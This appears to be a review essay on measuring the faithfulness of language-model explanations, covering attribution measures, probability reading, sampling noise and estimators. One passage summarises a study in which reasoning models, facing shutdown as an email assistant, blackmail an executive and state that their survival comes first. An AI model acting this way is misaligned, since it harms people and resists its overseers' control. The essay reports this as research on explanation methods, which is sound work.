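Passing by construction is not a fault in itself. An occlusion attribution says how far the score falls when each word goes, and that is true. But a perfect score on single deletions doesn't support any further claim, for example about deleting two words together. In "not bad", occlusion gives 0.7 to "not" and 0.4 to "bad". Adding them up would predict a fall of 1.1 from a probability of 0.8, which is impossible, and the actual fall is 0.3. (Impossibility theorems put some limits of this kind in general form.)

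It is sensible to test a method on something its designers did not optimize it for. Zhou and Shah's search did fairly well on several such tests. Removing words in the order of importance it assigned changed the label after 25.2% of the words on average, the lowest figure for any method they tried, although its correlation on single deletions was only 0.438. They also ran tests with planted reasons, where the researchers know an answer that the explanation method has no access to.

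*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) contains a more recent example of a guaranteed pass. It presents a system for matching patients to clinical trials, in which language models translate the patient's record and the trial's criteria into logic and a solver derives the decision. The proposed measure changes the facts that the system names as pivotal and counts how often the decision changes. The paper proves that its decision procedure always scores 1. This property is useful, but the score does not measure whether the language models read the patient's record correctly.

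### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Written explanations raise a different worry because the model being tested often writes them. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that the usual tests measure only self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together. In one test, researchers insert words into the input and count the explanation as unfaithful if the answer changes but the explanation does not mention the new words. Because this test does not examine the model's internal workings, it cannot rule out that one part of the network produces the answers while another produces matching explanations that do not describe how the answers were reached.

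To see how far the tests agree, Parcalabescu and Frank ran them on the same 11 models and five tasks. On e-SNLI, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. Part of that range comes from mixing explanations written after the answer with reasoning written before it, but scores on the reasoning tests alone still ranged from 1% to 58%. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 100% on two of the reasoning tests and 0% on the other three. It hardly responds to edits, which counts as a pass when the edit adds a misleading hint and as a failure when it removes part of the model's reasoning.

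Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, makes more use of the probabilities. It calculates how much each input token raised or lowered the probability of the answer, does the same for each token of the explanation and averages those results, then compares the two sets of contributions. A value of 1 means that the input tokens contributed to the answer and the explanation in the same proportions. For explanations written after the answer on e-SNLI, the models' average scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.18. Parcalabescu and Frank say that both CC-SHAP and a test by Siegel and colleagues, which compares the output distribution before and after an edit, still measure self-consistency.

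The term fits some tests better than others. Suppose a model's explanation is that an applicant's age decided its answer, and changing only the age does change the answer. The explanation then correctly describes cause and effect in the model's behavior, which is more than agreement between two statements. The objection is also weak against most attributions and rationales, because a separate method, rather than the model, produces them.

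The remaining argument is mostly the earlier one about mechanism, that a model could pass every behavioral test while producing its answers and explanations by separate routes. Parcalabescu and Frank want future work to examine the model's internals, but acknowledge it is unclear how different the two routes could be before an explanation stopped being faithful.

They do regard self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness, which suggests that a failed test should show that an explanation is unfaithful. This is doubtful for the test with inserted words because, as they note, the insertion may shift the model's focus to another part of the input. An explanation that cites that part could be accurate without mentioning the new words.

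### What an explanation claims

Even if a tester knows every probability exactly and only cares about behavior, the meaning of a highlighted word is still unclear. Take a model whose input can contain three cues, A, B and D. With none of them, the probability of its answer is 0.5. A and B are redundant, so either one adds 0.3 and both together also add 0.3. D adds 0.1, so with all three cues the answer's probability is 0.9.

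| Rationale | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score on it alone | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A and D | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

Of the single cues, D does better on comprehensiveness and A does better on the sufficiency gap. Removing A changes nothing because B is still there, yet A alone takes the score most of the way to 0.9. The best choice also depends on the measure when two cues are allowed, since A and B do better on comprehensiveness while A and D do better on the sufficiency gap. More measurement wouldn't resolve this, because the example already specifies the model's output for every input. D is the better choice for someone who wants to know which single cue's removal would lower the score most, and A (or B) is better for someone who wants to know which cue would nearly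 have been enough on its own.

Redundancy also makes an unchanged prediction hard to interpret. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that language models may keep predicting a sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses it, and they suggest this can be evidence against an explanation that cited those words. The unchanged prediction is good evidence that the words were not needed, but they might still have been enough for the prediction, as A nearly is here, if something else in the input or in the model's stored knowledge supported the same answer.

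Shanklin and colleagues call two measures rank-non-equivalent if, for some score and some input, they rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. One reversal is enough, so two measures can be rank-non-equivalent even if they rarely disagree in practice.

Their four-input example already showed such a reversal between comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap, and it also showed both conflicting with a third measure, infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in score that an attribution predicts and the actual change, so lower is better. One attribution in the example exactly predicts the effect of deleting each input on its own and has an infidelity of zero. But a rationale made of its two highest-ranked inputs has a comprehensiveness of 0.70 and a sufficiency gap of 0.95, both worse than for the rationales from the two rival attributions.

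They trace these conflicts to three choices that every such test has to make:

- the comparisons, which are the altered inputs the tester will try and the weight each one gets
- the assessment, which is the response to each comparison that counts in the explanation's favor
- the aggregation, which combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging them

The faithfulness of an explanation can be written as 𝒜[ℓ(ω; s)], where ω is a comparison drawn from a chosen distribution, ℓ is the assessment, s is the score and 𝒜 is the aggregation. Shanklin and colleagues call this formula the faithfulness functional, and they rewrite eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap each make a single comparison, so they have nothing to average. Faithfulness correlation replaces random sets of features with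 baseline values and correlates the resulting drops in the score with the sums of those features' attributions.

From this they conclude that the measures share one concept of faithfulness and differ in how they specify it. The measures agree partly because the framework only covers those that use the model through its scores on the original and altered inputs. It leaves out tests that retrain the model or change its internal state, so none of the eight measures represents the view that faithfulness is about mechanism.

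### Choosing the reasons for a credit refusal

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation can settle some of these choices, and they try this out on the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants. The procedure from Wells Fargo researchers takes the difference between the model's log-odds of default for the applicant and for a reference profile that the bank would approve, and divides it among factors such as credit history. It switches the factors one by one from the reference's values to the applicant's, records the change in log-odds at each switch, and averages each factor's changes over every possible order. The notice then names the factors with the largest averages.

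The notice is meant to tell applicants why the lender refused them instead of approving them, and where they fell short. An example method in the official guidance compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Both points favor a reference close to the borderline. The bank's procedure allows one, although its published illustration uses a profile at the favorable 75th percentile on every predictor.

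Factors that interact are harder to score. Suppose that a short credit history and high utilization (using most of one's available credit) raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is on the record. If the factors are added one at a time, the short history comes after high utilization in half of the possible orders and gets the whole 4, but gets nothing in the rest. It therefore averages 2, as does utilization.

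A notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the utilization would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the applicant's file had the wrong utilization figure, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

The bank could instead rank each factor by the effect of changing it alone. That would fix this case but fail in the opposite one, where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad and both are. Changing one factor then leaves the penalty in place, just as removing A left the score at 0.9, so neither factor gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a rule that handles both cases. Even a lender that knew every probability exactly would need a reason, from the law or the purpose of the notice, to name one pair of factors over another.

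This rules out a single faithfulness score that suits every purpose, but the probabilities still have many uses. A lender could define a principal reason as a factor that, if corrected, would lower the log-odds more than correcting any factor the notice omits. The model's outputs would then show whether a notice was accurate.

Written explanations often don't state their claims explicitly, though they could. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, asked language models to recommend a financial adviser for a client or to rate the risk in a prompt, and to list the three factors that had influenced them most. The researchers tested eight model configurations, four of which were GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning. They measured a factor's necessity by how often the answer changed when they changed only that factor. They measured its sufficiency by how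 often the answer stayed the same when they kept that factor and removed or masked the others.

In the adviser task, the order in which a model listed its reasons for choosing an adviser had an average correlation of 0.349 with necessity and 0.354 with sufficiency. The necessity and sufficiency orders did not agree well with each other either, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.35 across the models, compared with 0.38 to 0.87 in the risk task. Claude Sonnet 5's lists matched necessity fairly well, at 0.571, but sufficiency only weakly, at 0.273.

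These figures are rough, because Pawar and colleagues counted changed answers over three runs instead of reading probabilities. With three valid runs, a factor could only get one of four scores, so there must have been many ties. Even so, a model that ranks a client's assets first could be right under one interpretation and wrong under the other. A tester could remove the ambiguity by asking the model which single change would have altered its answer, then check the reply directly.

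## Measurements of whether the probabilities can be read reliably

A tester can read a classifier's score directly. This is harder with a language model, because its answer may run to several tokens, have several wordings, or come after pages of reasoning.

### Three output distributions

A language model computes its next-token distribution in a single run. The distribution over complete answers gives the probability that the whole reply means, say, "positive", however the model words it. A third distribution covers the answers a model reaches after writing out its reasoning. The three are practically the same when a model replies with a single-token label and no reasoning, but otherwise they can differ a great deal.

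In direct reading, the tester takes the answer's probability from the next-token distribution. For answers of more than one token, the tester multiplies the probabilities of successive tokens. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) does this for numbers that some models write digit by digit. The probability of "23" is the probability of "2" times the probability of "3" after "2". A "2" counts as the whole answer only if the model would stop there, since otherwise the probability of "2" would include that of "20".

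The tester then has to add up the probabilities of the different wordings of one answer. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) sums the probabilities of "True", "true" and "TRUE", with and without a leading space. That works for a label, but nobody can list every wording of an answer to an open question. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) gives the example of "umbrella", "Umbrella" and "parasol", and tries two approximations. The first computes the probabilities of a fixed list of answers, but these were all close to zero. The second generates 100 answers and clusters them.

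The remaining method is repeated sampling. The tester runs the same prompt many times and counts the answers. This works for all three distributions and doesn't require token probabilities, but it adds sampling error.

### When the first token is not the answer

Reading the probabilities directly assumes that the model is about to answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that chat models' first-token probabilities were a poor guide to the text they went on to write. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared first-token and written answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. Gemma-7B scored 30.2% by its first token and 50.8% by its written answer, while one Mistral model's scores were almost equal (53.2% and 53.6%).

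The problem persists in newer models. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Three gave accuracies between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth, which used the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position of a chat reply, gave 21.1%, no better than guessing. A similar comparison found a gap of 12.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 on Mistral-7B, so a tester has to check each model separately.

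Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, traced one such failure to an instruction quoted in the prompt. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave "A" a probability of almost exactly 1 and the five numbers a combined probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹². When allowed to continue, the model wrote "A" and then "50", answering the quoted question first. Deleting the quoted instruction removed this behavior in the three Qwen3 models they tested.

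Rescaling the permitted answers' probabilities to sum to 1 hides how much probability the model gives to other replies. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend adding up the unscaled probabilities of the permitted answers' first tokens. On this prompt, the median total was below one half in all nine models they tested. Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the median above one half in all nine.

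They also checked whether the forecasts predicted which questions a reader got right, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average for the three Qwen3 models rose from 0.493 to 0.615 with the added words. A reading can still be useful when the possible answers have a low total probability. In another test, they asked models whether a proposed answer to a trivia question was correct. "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 5.1 × 10⁻⁸, yet the rescaled probability of "True" reached 0.860 on the same measure.

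For a faithfulness test, the danger is that deleting a word changes how the reply begins. In this invented example, a deletion makes the model more likely to open with something other than a label:

| Input | "positive" | "negative" | Other openings | "positive", rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| One word deleted | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Deleting the word gives a comprehensiveness of 0.30 on the raw probabilities and zero on the rescaled ones. If the other openings are phrases like "This review is", followed by the same verdicts in the same proportions, zero is correct. If they are refusals, the word affected whether the model answered at all, and rescaling hides that. The tester can find out which by letting the model continue its replies. Starting every reply with the same fixed words is a reasonable remedy, but the score then measures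 the model's behavior after those words, and people may not use the model that way.

### Probability split among wordings

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that a model divides probability between "computer" and "PC" even when both are right, so a correct answer can receive less probability than a wrong one that has only one common wording. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this division cannot change which option ranks first if the total probability on strings outside the list of options is smaller than the gap in probability between the top two options.

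That condition protects the predicted answer, but the comprehensiveness score can still be misleading. Suppose "computer" has a probability of 0.55, "telephone" has 0.20, and everything else has 0.25. The gap between the top two answers is 0.35, so the prediction is safe. If deleting a word moves 0.20 from "computer" to "PC", the measured comprehensiveness is 0.20, even though the two words mean the same thing and their combined probability hasn't changed. Both studies used older models, but this arithmetic applies to any model that spreads its probability over several wordings.

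Summing over wordings can also overstate an answer's probability if the tester looks only at first tokens. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) sums the first-token probabilities of every accepted name for an answer, and describes models that start correctly and then name someone else. In one example, the right answer was Adam Smith and the model wrote "Adam Lambert". The probability of "Adam" includes both names, so the tester has to measure enough of each name to identify one person.

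### Prompt wording and temperature

An edit that doesn't change a prompt's meaning can still change the probabilities. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five worked examples before each of 1,000 MMLU questions and changed only the order of the examples. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8% across five orders. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change a model's output, and that asking for an explanation can lower its accuracy. If the request for an explanation comes before the answer, the explanation may be for a different answer from the one the model would otherwise have given.

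Some changes to the prompt are easy to miss. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), recomputing the most probable first token reproduced the stored output on 96–99% of questions for most models. The rate was only 83% for a small Llama model whose chat software inserts the current date into the prompt.

If deleting a highlighted word lowers the model's probability by 0.1, that is weak evidence that the word mattered if adding a comma elsewhere lowers it just as much. The tester also needs to measure the effect of harmless edits like the comma, and count only the part of the deletion's effect that exceeds it.

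Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the software draws a token. The software divides each token's logit, the raw number from which the model computes its probability, by the temperature T. With two possible answers, this simply divides the log-odds by T. The effect on the earlier "not bad" example is large:

| Temperature | "positive" for "not bad" | "positive" for "bad" | Comprehensiveness of "not" |
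|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

Every row of the table uses the same model. By convention, reported token probabilities refer to a temperature of 1, so a tester who samples at another temperature estimates a different distribution. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so every answer looks certain.

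### Variation between identical runs

A temperature of zero removes the random draw but doesn't guarantee identical results. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the calculations. The same prompt can therefore get different probabilities depending on how many other requests are processed with it.

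In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by running prompts 50 times in batches with varying other prompts, on four models and four kinds of processor. About 90% of the probabilities they recorded moved by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% moved by as much as 5%. The variation looks small mainly because most of the recorded tokens had probabilities near zero. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied much more, and this variation grew with batch size.

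Near-certain answers look stable in probability because of the formula that turns logits into probabilities. Fu and colleagues found that the logits themselves varied by similar amounts whatever the probability. With two options, a small change d in the log-odds changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)d, which is 0.25d at 0.5 but only 0.01d at 0.99. If a tester uses log-odds as the score, the noise is about as large for near-certain answers as for uncertain ones.

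Switching software can also change a model's output more than repeating a run does. Verma switched Qwen3-8B between two programs for the same part of the calculation, and the generated text differed on 52–55% of prompts, against less than 1% when the program stayed the same. Accuracy changed much less, from 90.2% to 92.6% in one comparison. These figures compare text rather than probabilities, and one changed token can change the rest of a reply. Still, the tester should run the original and altered inputs on the same software.

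People who run their own models can remove the batch effect. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes software that gives identical outputs whatever else is in the batch. Users of a commercial service have less control. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" for two weeks and found that the log-probabilities fluctuated around an average. They also monitored 189 services every hour for over four months and detected 37 lasting shifts, which they suspect came from undisclosed changes to the model or its software. Averaging several readings reduces the fluctuation, and alternating between the original and altered inputs guards against a shift partway through the test.

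### Answers that follow written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Once a model has written "so the total is 18", the next-token probability of "18" as the final answer is likely to be close to 1, because the model only has to repeat what is already on the page. The real uncertainty was in which reasoning the model would write. Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, give the average over possible explanations as

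p(a | q) = Σₑ p(a | q, e) · p(e | q)

where q is the question, a the answer and e one possible piece of reasoning. Reading the answer's probability after a single piece of reasoning gives only one p(a | q, e).

Suppose a model's reasoning leads to "yes" 70% of the time and to "no" the rest of the time. The probability of "yes" is 0.99 after the first kind of reasoning and 0.01 after the second. The average probability is 0.696, but a single reading gives either 0.99 or 0.01. Now suppose that deleting a phrase from the question lowers the share of reasoning that leads to "yes" to 40%. The average then falls by about 0.29. A tester who takes one reading before the deletion and one after it will see no change 46% of the time, a fall of 0.98 42% of the time, and a rise of 0.98 12% of the time.

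A high probability on the first token of the reasoning seems to reflect a habit of phrasing more than a commitment to an answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B puts nearly all its probability on one opening token. The model got about as many answers right when the software forced it to start with a different token from among the 20 most probable.

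The better approach is to stop the reasoning at some point, let the model finish it many times, and count how often each answer appears. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, did this at successive points for sixteen open models on four benchmarks. In one case, 12 was the most probable answer at first, but 18 later overtook it. Most summaries of these probabilities would miss such a switch. If the probabilities of two answers go from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.7, the model is exactly as uncertain as before, but it now favors the other answer.

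They also measured how far into its reasoning a model settles on one answer with a probability of at least 0.8. This point varied about twice as much among pieces of reasoning from the same model on the same benchmark as between models, so a single reading at any fixed point is unreliable.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used resampling to test the reasons models state. In their main scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail. They cut each one off before a given sentence, generated 100 new continuations, and compared how often the model chose blackmail and the alternatives.

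Removing a sentence once was often not enough, because the model wrote the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared, and used the number of attempts as a measure of its resilience. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect. These results give little support to the natural reading that the remark about survival reveals the model's motive. The researchers acknowledge that the results don't rule out that motive, since it could influence the model without appearing in the text.

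They also inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect, but sentences that the model itself produced at that point sometimes eliminated the blackmail. So when a handwritten edit has no effect, the reason may only be that the model was unlikely to write that sentence there.

Another experiment examined how hints affect a model's reasoning when the model doesn't mention them. The researchers found 40 MMLU questions on which a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, made a wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they took reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, copied its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 endings. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. The hint had apparently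 biased many small steps, so a reader could not trace the wrong answer to a single false sentence.

A test with job applications gave a similar result. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in name and email address, using eight prompts on which its answer varied from run to run. On average, differences in the kinds of sentences that appeared in its reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the difference in interview decisions between Black women and White men. A single run gives only one yes or no per candidate, so measuring this difference requires many runs.

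The main drawback is that generating 100 continuations for every sentence takes a lot of computing. The frequencies also depend on the sampling settings. The blackmail experiments used a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, so their results describe the model under those settings.

### Which interfaces return probabilities

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can compute its whole next-token distribution, but commercial interfaces return less. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues tried every model available through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 services that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, for 5 to 20 tokens. These services covered all the available xAI models, several from OpenAI, and many open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

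Newer commercial models often give less access to their probabilities. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) reads the probabilities of the top 20 tokens for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but relies on repeated sampling for GPT-5. In March 2026, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) compared log-probabilities for open models but used generated text for closed ones, whose probabilities it could not access. Access also depends on the API provider. In April 2026, *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing models' outputs, listed selected open models as returning probabilities through Fireworks and Together, while many models on OpenRouter did not.

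A list of the 20 most likely tokens is enough for many tests. If the original answer drops off the list after a deletion, its probability must be below 0.05, so the error in the measured fall in probability is also below 0.05. The error in log-odds has no limit, because the missing probability could be 0.04 or one in a billion. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* excludes any reading in which the valid answers among the returned tokens add up to less than 0.90. That rule is sensible for estimating a whole distribution, but in a faithfulness test it could discard the deletions that had the most effect.

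### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with a probability of 0.8 are correct. Calibration matters to a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis, but a faithfulness test does not require it, because a wrong or overconfident probability is still the model's own. If a model gives a hostile review a 0.99 probability of being positive, and deleting "brilliant" lowers that to 0.20, the word strongly influenced the prediction, even though the prediction was bad.

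*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's uncertainty entirely from the model's own probabilities, without using the right answer. It proves that a model can become more certain as it reasons without becoming more likely to be correct.

Methods for improving calibration can interfere with a faithfulness test. One common method adjusts the temperature, and in the "not bad" example, changing the temperature produced comprehensiveness scores from 0.42 to 0.93. Becker and Soatto give more weight to reasoning that follows logically from the question, to better estimate whether the answer is right. A faithfulness test should instead weight each piece of reasoning by how often the model produces it, even if it is illogical. However, if a system corrects its probabilities before anyone acts on them, as when a bank lends based on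 a recalibrated estimate of default, the explanation has to describe the correction too.

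## Proofs about estimates: unbiasedness and convergence

A tester who can only sample a model's answers has to estimate the model's probabilities. An estimate is unbiased if its average over repeated samples equals the true quantity. It is statistically consistent if it converges to the true quantity as the sample grows.

Suppose a model calls a review positive with probability 0.8, and a tester samples n answers. The fraction of "positive" answers is unbiased because it averages 0.8 for any n, and statistically consistent because it converges to 0.8 as n grows. If the tester uses only the first answer, counting it as 1 or 0, the estimate is still unbiased, but collecting more answers doesn't improve it. Testers sometimes add one imaginary "positive" and one imaginary "negative" to the count to avoid estimates of exactly 0 or 1. With ten sampled answers, this estimate averages (8 + 1)/12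 = 0.75, so it is biased, but it converges to 0.8 because the two extra answers matter less as n grows.

An estimate is unbiased or convergent only with respect to a particular quantity. Sampling at a temperature of 2, for example, gives an unbiased estimate of the probability at that temperature, not at a temperature of 1. *IDEA* (He, Jiang et al., 2026) describes a system for decisions such as loan approvals. A language model judges combinations of factors in words like "likely", and the system fits a regression to those judgments. When an application leaves some factors open, the language model fills them in 50 times and the system averages the regression's outputs. The paper calls this average unbiased, which is true as an estimate of the regression's average probability, but the language model might approve the loan with a different probability if asked directly.

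### How often a change alters the answer

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations in which a model rates each factor's importance from 0 to 1. In a hiring question, the factors might include the candidates' identities, punctuality and qualifications. To check a rating, the tester replaces that factor and sees whether the model's answer changes.

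Let Δ be the probability that a randomly chosen replacement changes the answer. The tester tries n replacements and computes

D = (number of replacements that changed the answer) / n

Each check gives 1 with probability Δ and 0 otherwise, so it averages Δ. The average of n checks also averages Δ, which makes D unbiased. Squaring a 1 or a 0 leaves it unchanged, so the average square of a single check is also Δ, and its variance is Δ − Δ² = Δ(1 − Δ). The variances of independent checks add up, and dividing their total by n divides the variance by n²:

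Var(D) = nΔ(1 − Δ) / n² = Δ(1 − Δ) / n

The variance shrinks to zero as n grows, so D is also statistically consistent. But Zhang and colleagues use only three replacements by default. With three replacements, the standard deviation of D is 0.29 if Δ is 0.5. If Δ is 0.2, all three checks leave the answer unchanged 51% of the time. These estimates can be useful when averaged over hundreds of questions, but they are poor evidence about one factor in one question.

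### When sampled answers differ by chance

Zhang and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0, so an unchanged input should nearly always get the same answer. At higher temperatures, the flip rate (the share of checks in which the answer changes) can be badly misleading. Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Two answers to the same input will differ with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so a replacement that has no effect will appear to change the answer 42% of the time. The flip rate is still an unbiased estimate of how often two sampled answers differ, but the tester wanted to know whether the replacement had an effect.

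Subtracting 0.42 does not solve the problem. If a replacement changes the probability of A from p to q, the two answers differ with probability p + q − 2pq. For p = 0.7:

| Probability of A after the replacement | Chance that the answers differ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 |

A replacement that makes A more likely has a lower flip rate than one that does nothing. If p is 0.5, the flip rate is 0.5 whatever the replacement does. When the original answer is sampled only once, the flip rate for an irrelevant replacement converges to 0.3 if that answer was A and 0.7 if it was B, and running more checks won't fix this.

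A similar problem occurs in real data. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answers to 14.9% of the questions. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answers to 14.1% of them, a statistically indistinguishable rate. Someone who had tried only the gender swap could easily have concluded that the model was sensitive to gender.

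Comparing fractions is safer than comparing individual answers. The tester samples many answers to the full input and many to the altered one, finds the fraction of each set that matches the predicted answer, and subtracts the second fraction from the first. The difference is an unbiased estimate of comprehensiveness. With 100 answers to "not bad" and 100 to "bad", the estimate would average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05.

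The tester should choose the predicted answer using a separate sample from the one used to estimate its probability, though. If a model is split evenly between two answers and the tester samples 20 answers, the more frequent one will have an average share of 0.59. If the tester then draws a new sample after deleting an irrelevant word, that answer's share will average 0.5, so the deletion will appear to lower the score by 0.09.

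### Distances between sampled distributions

Some tests measure how much the whole distribution changes, often using the total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. When the only answers are "yes" and "no", it is the absolute difference between the two probabilities of "yes".

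Suppose a tester collects two sets of n answers from the same model, which outputs "yes" and "no" equally often. The true distance is zero, but the two sets will rarely contain the same number of "yes" answers, and the absolute value turns every mismatch into a positive distance.

To find the average, add the "yes" answers in one set to the "no" answers in the other. This total behaves like the number of heads in 2n fair coin tosses, and it differs from n by exactly the difference between the two "yes" counts. The average distance therefore follows from a standard result about coin tosses:

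average distance = C(2n, n) / 4ⁿ ≈ 1 / √(πn)

Here C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. The average distance is about 0.13 with 20 answers in each set and 0.06 with 100. The estimate is statistically consistent, but halving its bias requires about four times as many answers.

The bias also depends on how uncertain the model is. With sets of 20, the average distance is about 0.02 if the model outputs "yes" with probability 0.99, but 0.37 if it is equally likely to give any of ten answers. Ranking deletions by sampled distance will therefore tend to favor inputs on which the model was already uncertain.

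The squared difference can be corrected exactly. If a and b are the fractions of "yes" in two samples of n answers, and p and q are the true probabilities, then (a − b)² averages

(p − q)² + p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n

The last two terms are the sampling variances, and a(1 − a)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the first of them. The corrected estimate is therefore

(a − b)² − a(1 − a)/(n − 1) − b(1 − b)/(n − 1)

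With 14 "yes" answers out of 20 in one sample and 10 out of 20 in the other, the squared difference is 0.04 before correction and about 0.016 after it. With 11 and 10 "yes" answers, the corrected value is −0.024. The true squared difference can't be negative, but the tester should keep negative estimates when averaging over many inputs, since changing them to zero would bring the bias back. When there are more than two possible answers, the tester can correct each answer's squared difference separately and add the results.

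No correction can make an estimate of the total variation distance itself unbiased for every p and q. The expected value of any estimate based on a fixed number of answers is a polynomial in the true probabilities, and no polynomial has the sharp corner that the distance has at p = q. Log-odds also have no unbiased estimate, because they grow without limit in magnitude as the probability approaches 0 or 1, while a polynomial stays bounded.

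A tester who only wants to know whether an edit had any effect can use a permutation test, as Yang and colleagues did. They took 100 patient descriptions and asked two Llama models three yes/no questions about each patient's care. For each question, they sampled 10 answers to the original description and 10 to an edited one. They then shuffled the 20 answers into two random groups and recalculated the distance, repeating this 10,000 times. If the edit had no effect, the real distance would have the same upward bias as the shuffled ones, so the comparison is fair. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar approach for free text, using numerical representations of each reply's meaning.

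The edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the language more uncertain or more colorful. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the distance was larger than chance would explain. But in 12 of those 14, Yang and colleagues could not distinguish the distance from that produced by paraphrases meant to change a similar share of the text.

### Rewarding honest reports

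Zhang and colleagues use the flip rate D to reward a model for honestly reporting how important each of its factors is. If the model rates a factor at r, its reward for that factor is −(r − D)², and its total reward is the sum over all factors. They call this the Counterfactual Brier Score, after Glenn Brier's 1950 rule for scoring probability forecasts.

To see why honesty pays, split the error into two parts:

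r − D = (r − Δ) + (Δ − D)

Squaring this gives (r − Δ)² + 2(r − Δ)(Δ − D) + (Δ − D)². Since D is unbiased, Δ − D averages zero and the middle term disappears. The last term averages to the variance of D, so the average penalty is

(r − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The model's report can't affect the variance, so r = Δ gives the best average payoff. The proof requires only that D be unbiased, so even one replacement per factor is enough. It also holds when the tester checks only some factors, as long as each has a fixed, nonzero chance of being chosen regardless of the report.

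"Honest" here means that the rating matches the flip rate. In the earlier example, an irrelevant replacement appears to change the answer 42% of the time, so the model would score best by rating an irrelevant factor at 0.42.

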